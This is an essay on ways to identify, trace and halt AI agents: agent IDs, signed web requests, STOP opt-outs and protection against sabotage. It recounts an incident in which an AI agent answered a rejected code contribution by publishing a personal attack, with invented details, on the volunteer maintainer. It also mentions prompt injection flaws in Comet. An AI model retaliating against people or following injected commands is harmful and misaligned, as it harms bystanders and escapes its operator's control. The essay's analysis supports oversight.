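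*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could come with other information, such as certifications, and help people respond to incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls this extra information an "agent card". At the clinic, the system might work like this:

1. The company that runs the agent gives the patient's session an ID.
2. The agent includes the ID when it cancels the appointment.
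3. The clinic looks up the ID and finds the agent card, with the company's name and contact details.
4. The clinic reports the mistake. The company uses its own records to find the session and the patient, and halts that session without affecting other customers.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares the last step to the process numbers in a computer's operating system, which let someone act on one program without shutting down the rest.

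An agent's ID must be easy for an ordinary person to pass on. Few people will copy down 40 random characters from a phone call, so a voice agent would need to read out a short code or send it by text. The blue signs at rail crossings already combine a short number with a staffed phone line.

Chan's scheme also has a weakness when someone tries to stop an agent. If each session has its own ID, an agent whose ID a clinic blocked yesterday could start a new session and call again today. The card therefore needs to link every session to a lasting identity for the operator.

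These schemes are still mostly proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) stated in November of that year that it was too early to know whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

### How an agent signs a web request

Signed web requests are further along. A user-agent string is only text, so any program can send another program's name. A digital signature is much harder to fake because making one requires a secret key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for signing the requests that agents send to websites. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google.

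The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text. According to an earlier draft, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), this must include the destination, the times when the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
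3. The website rebuilds the same text from the request that arrived, fetches the operator's public keys and picks the one that matches the fingerprint.
4. If the signature matches, the website knows that someone with the private key signed the request, and can decide whether to let the agent in.

The expiry time limits how long a copied request will work. If a signature is valid from 12:00 to 12:01, a copy of the request sent at 12:05 will fail. A copy sent within the minute might still work, so the draft recommends adding a number that the agent uses only once.

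TinyFish points out that a signature covers only the parts of a request that it lists. Those parts don't have to include the body, which might contain an order or a comment. If the signature doesn't cover the body, someone could change an order from one ticket to ten and the signature would still be valid. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) makes the broader point that a website can know exactly who runs an agent and still not want what the agent is doing.

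Signatures help website owners far more than anyone else, because they pass between computers and visitors to the site never see them.

| Method | What an ordinary person learns | What a website owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or written disclosure | That it is an AI and, under the EU guidelines, whom it acts for | The same, if somebody reads it |
| User-agent string | Nothing | A name that anyone can copy |
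| Published internet addresses | Nothing | Whether the request came from the operator's computers |
| Signed request | Nothing, unless the website displays it | Which operator's key signed the request |
| Agent ID with a card | Possibly whom to contact | The same, and possibly which session was involved |

Of the 30 agents in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Even if all of them did, it wouldn't help the receptionist, because a phone call isn't a web request. Websites could pass on some of the benefit by showing a label beside a comment or booking from a signed agent, with a link for reporting it.

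### Why replying STOP works

People can already stop some automated messages without knowing who runs the software. In the United States, anyone who gets a robotext can reply "stop". The sender must also accept "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe", and must act within ten business days, according to Kelley Drye. After that, the sender may not send the person robocalls or robotexts that require consent.

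One-click unsubscribe works similarly for email. The sender puts a web address in a part of the message that readers don't normally see, and the email program turns it into a button. Pressing the button sends the sender's computer a request to take that person off the list.

Both methods use the channel the message came through, so recipients don't have to search for a phone number. A simple program can recognize a fixed word or a click. Recipients don't have to prove who they are or give a reason. There is normally a business that a regulator can punish for ignoring a request.

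A STOP request affects only the person who makes it. If a prankster replies STOP to a shop's text, the shop's other customers still get their texts. That makes it safe to give everyone this control, whereas a stop button on a taxi also affects the rider.

Regulators have struggled to decide how much one STOP reply should cover. The FCC planned to make a single reply end all of a company's robocalls and robotexts, including those on unrelated matters. According to Mondaq, businesses said people who wanted to stop advertisements might also lose reminders about doctor's appointments. Companies with several divisions also had trouble passing a request from one division to the others. The FCC postponed the rule in January 2026 and has since revised it to give callers more flexibility, according to Readymode's *New FCC Compliance Changes To Keep An Eye On in 2026*.

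AI agents have no common equivalent. Of the 30 in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, but these controls are for users. The American opt-out covers calls with an artificial voice, so it should apply to many AI phone calls. It covers texts only if the sender used an autodialer, a machine for contacting numbers automatically, so it may not cover an agent that writes one personal message to one person.

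Ten business days is also too long for an agent that can send hundreds of messages in an afternoon. Software can recognize the word "stop" immediately, so a rule for agents could reasonably require them to comply within minutes.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every change to involve a human who understands it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him online and published a post of about 1,100 words, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details.

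The agent was fairly easy to recognize. Willison (2026), a programmer, noticed that its profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested that it used OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. But Shambaugh had no way to find out who was running the agent. OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no company could switch off all the agents that used it.

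Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed to be the operator to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This worked as an improvised digital signature, because only someone who controlled the account could post the code there.

The agent worked for 59 hours with no long break and published the attack eight hours in, according to activity records from GitHub, the website where it submitted its code. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints a later post by Shambaugh, describes these records. The agent apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

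The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator had usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said nobody had told the agent to attack Shambaugh, but left it running for six days after it did. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account then went quiet, according to his report on the operator's message.

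The agent had used AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. If Shambaugh had somehow reached one of them, that company could have cut off the agent's access to its model, but the operator could have switched to another company's.

Nobody has established how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can check the operator's story without a name or full records. Whichever is true, Shambaugh could not reach the person responsible until that person chose to appear.

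He was also unusually well prepared, because he understood how such agents work and had time to publish a reply the same day. Someone who runs a small restaurant might not realize that an angry review came from software.

### Privacy, forgery and agents that nobody registers

Making operators traceable could expose people who have done nothing wrong. A patient comparing prices may not want every clinic to know who they are, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Shambaugh found clues about the operator's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

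License plates offer a reasonable compromise because anyone can read and report one, but a passer-by can't use it to look up the owner's address. An agent's ID could likewise name the company that runs the service, which would keep the user's name on file and release it only when the law requires. *Visibility into AI Agents* allows for this by limiting who can see identifiers. The Commission's guidelines seem to demand more, since they require an agent to disclose the person it acts for. That makes sense when the agent books a table in someone's name, but is harder to justify when it only asks about prices.

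Dishonest operators can also forge an identity. A scammer's agent can claim to be calling for the patient's bank, and a spoken disclosure does not protect against that. Signatures offer more protection, although thieves can steal keys. A scammer can also register a new website, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The signature would prove only that the requests came from that website's operator, so people would still need to know whether to trust the operator. The Commission suggests that Europe's digital identity wallets could hold verified statements about an agent and its permissions, which could link the agent to a checked person or business.

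The hardest problem is agents like MJ Rathbun, which people put together from free software on their own computers. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but exempts providers of free components, such as a model that someone else builds into an agent. The Act also excuses private individuals from the duties of "deployers", the people who use a system. The provider must design the agent to disclose what it is, but it may be hard to say who the provider of a home-built agent is, let alone find them.

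Websites also can't assume that every unsigned request comes from a rogue agent, because human visitors don't sign their requests either. A missing signature, like an unlit status light on a truck, is therefore ambiguous.

It seems more practical to put the duty on the services that agents need to reach people. Even a home-built agent needs an email account, a phone number or a profile on a site such as GitHub. Those services could require account holders to mark automated accounts and provide a working contact address, which the service would keep private. If the operator didn't answer a complaint, the service could suspend the account. Shambaugh also called for platforms to have such obligations. Some operators would lie, and anonymous accounts have legitimate uses, but an outsider would at least have somebody to write to.

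### Stops as a tool for sabotage

If outsiders could halt an agent, some would do it to cause trouble. A supplier might stop a rival's sales agent, or an angry customer might shut down a charity's booking service.

The danger of malicious or mistaken stop requests depends mostly on how much each request stops. Suppose an agent deals with 200 people a week, and each has a 1% chance of sending one. If any of them could halt the whole agent, the chance of at least one halt in a week would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each request ended only that person's own conversation, the agent would lose an average of two conversations out of 200. These figures are invented, but they show why everyone can be allowed to stop their own conversation but not the whole agent.

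Security is another reason to limit what a stop command can do. Agents that read web pages and emails can mistake a stranger's text for instructions, a weakness called prompt injection. Researchers found several such flaws in Comet in 2025, including one that let a malicious page give it commands, so developers have good reason to make agents ignore orders from strangers. A separate, simple program could check incoming messages for one fixed stop word and block further contact with that sender. Stopping then wouldn't depend on the AI model, and the word couldn't trigger any other action.

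Such a stop would have helped Shambaugh only a little. It could have prevented further messages to him, but the attack was a public post about him. Letting people block every post that mentions them would go too far, since politicians could use it against critics. A complaint to the site hosting the post is a slower but better remedy.

### No scene, no license plate

An official can see that a driverless car has stopped, open its door and put a patrol car in front of it. Nobody can physically inspect or block a software agent in this way. If an agent stops writing to a clinic, the receptionist can't tell whether someone has switched it off or it has moved on to another clinic. Only the operator or the service that hosts the agent's account could usefully confirm that it has stopped.

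An agent can open a new account in minutes, with a new name and no link to the old one, whereas a car's license plate stays with one vehicle and leads to a registered owner.

An even bigger difference is that agents can be copied. A tow truck has only one car to remove, but an operator can run the same agent on several computers and restart it from a saved file, so stopping one copy doesn't stop the others. An effective order to stop therefore has to apply to the operator and every copy they run, which again depends on knowing who the operator is.

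Software agents have some advantages over the car. A service can suspend an agent's account without sending a technician. Software also leaves records, so the clinic can restore a cancelled appointment if nobody has taken the slot. Most agents can stop suddenly without hurting anyone, whereas a stopped car can block an ambulance. The main exception is an agent halfway through a task, such as one that has cancelled a traveler's flight but not yet booked the replacement.
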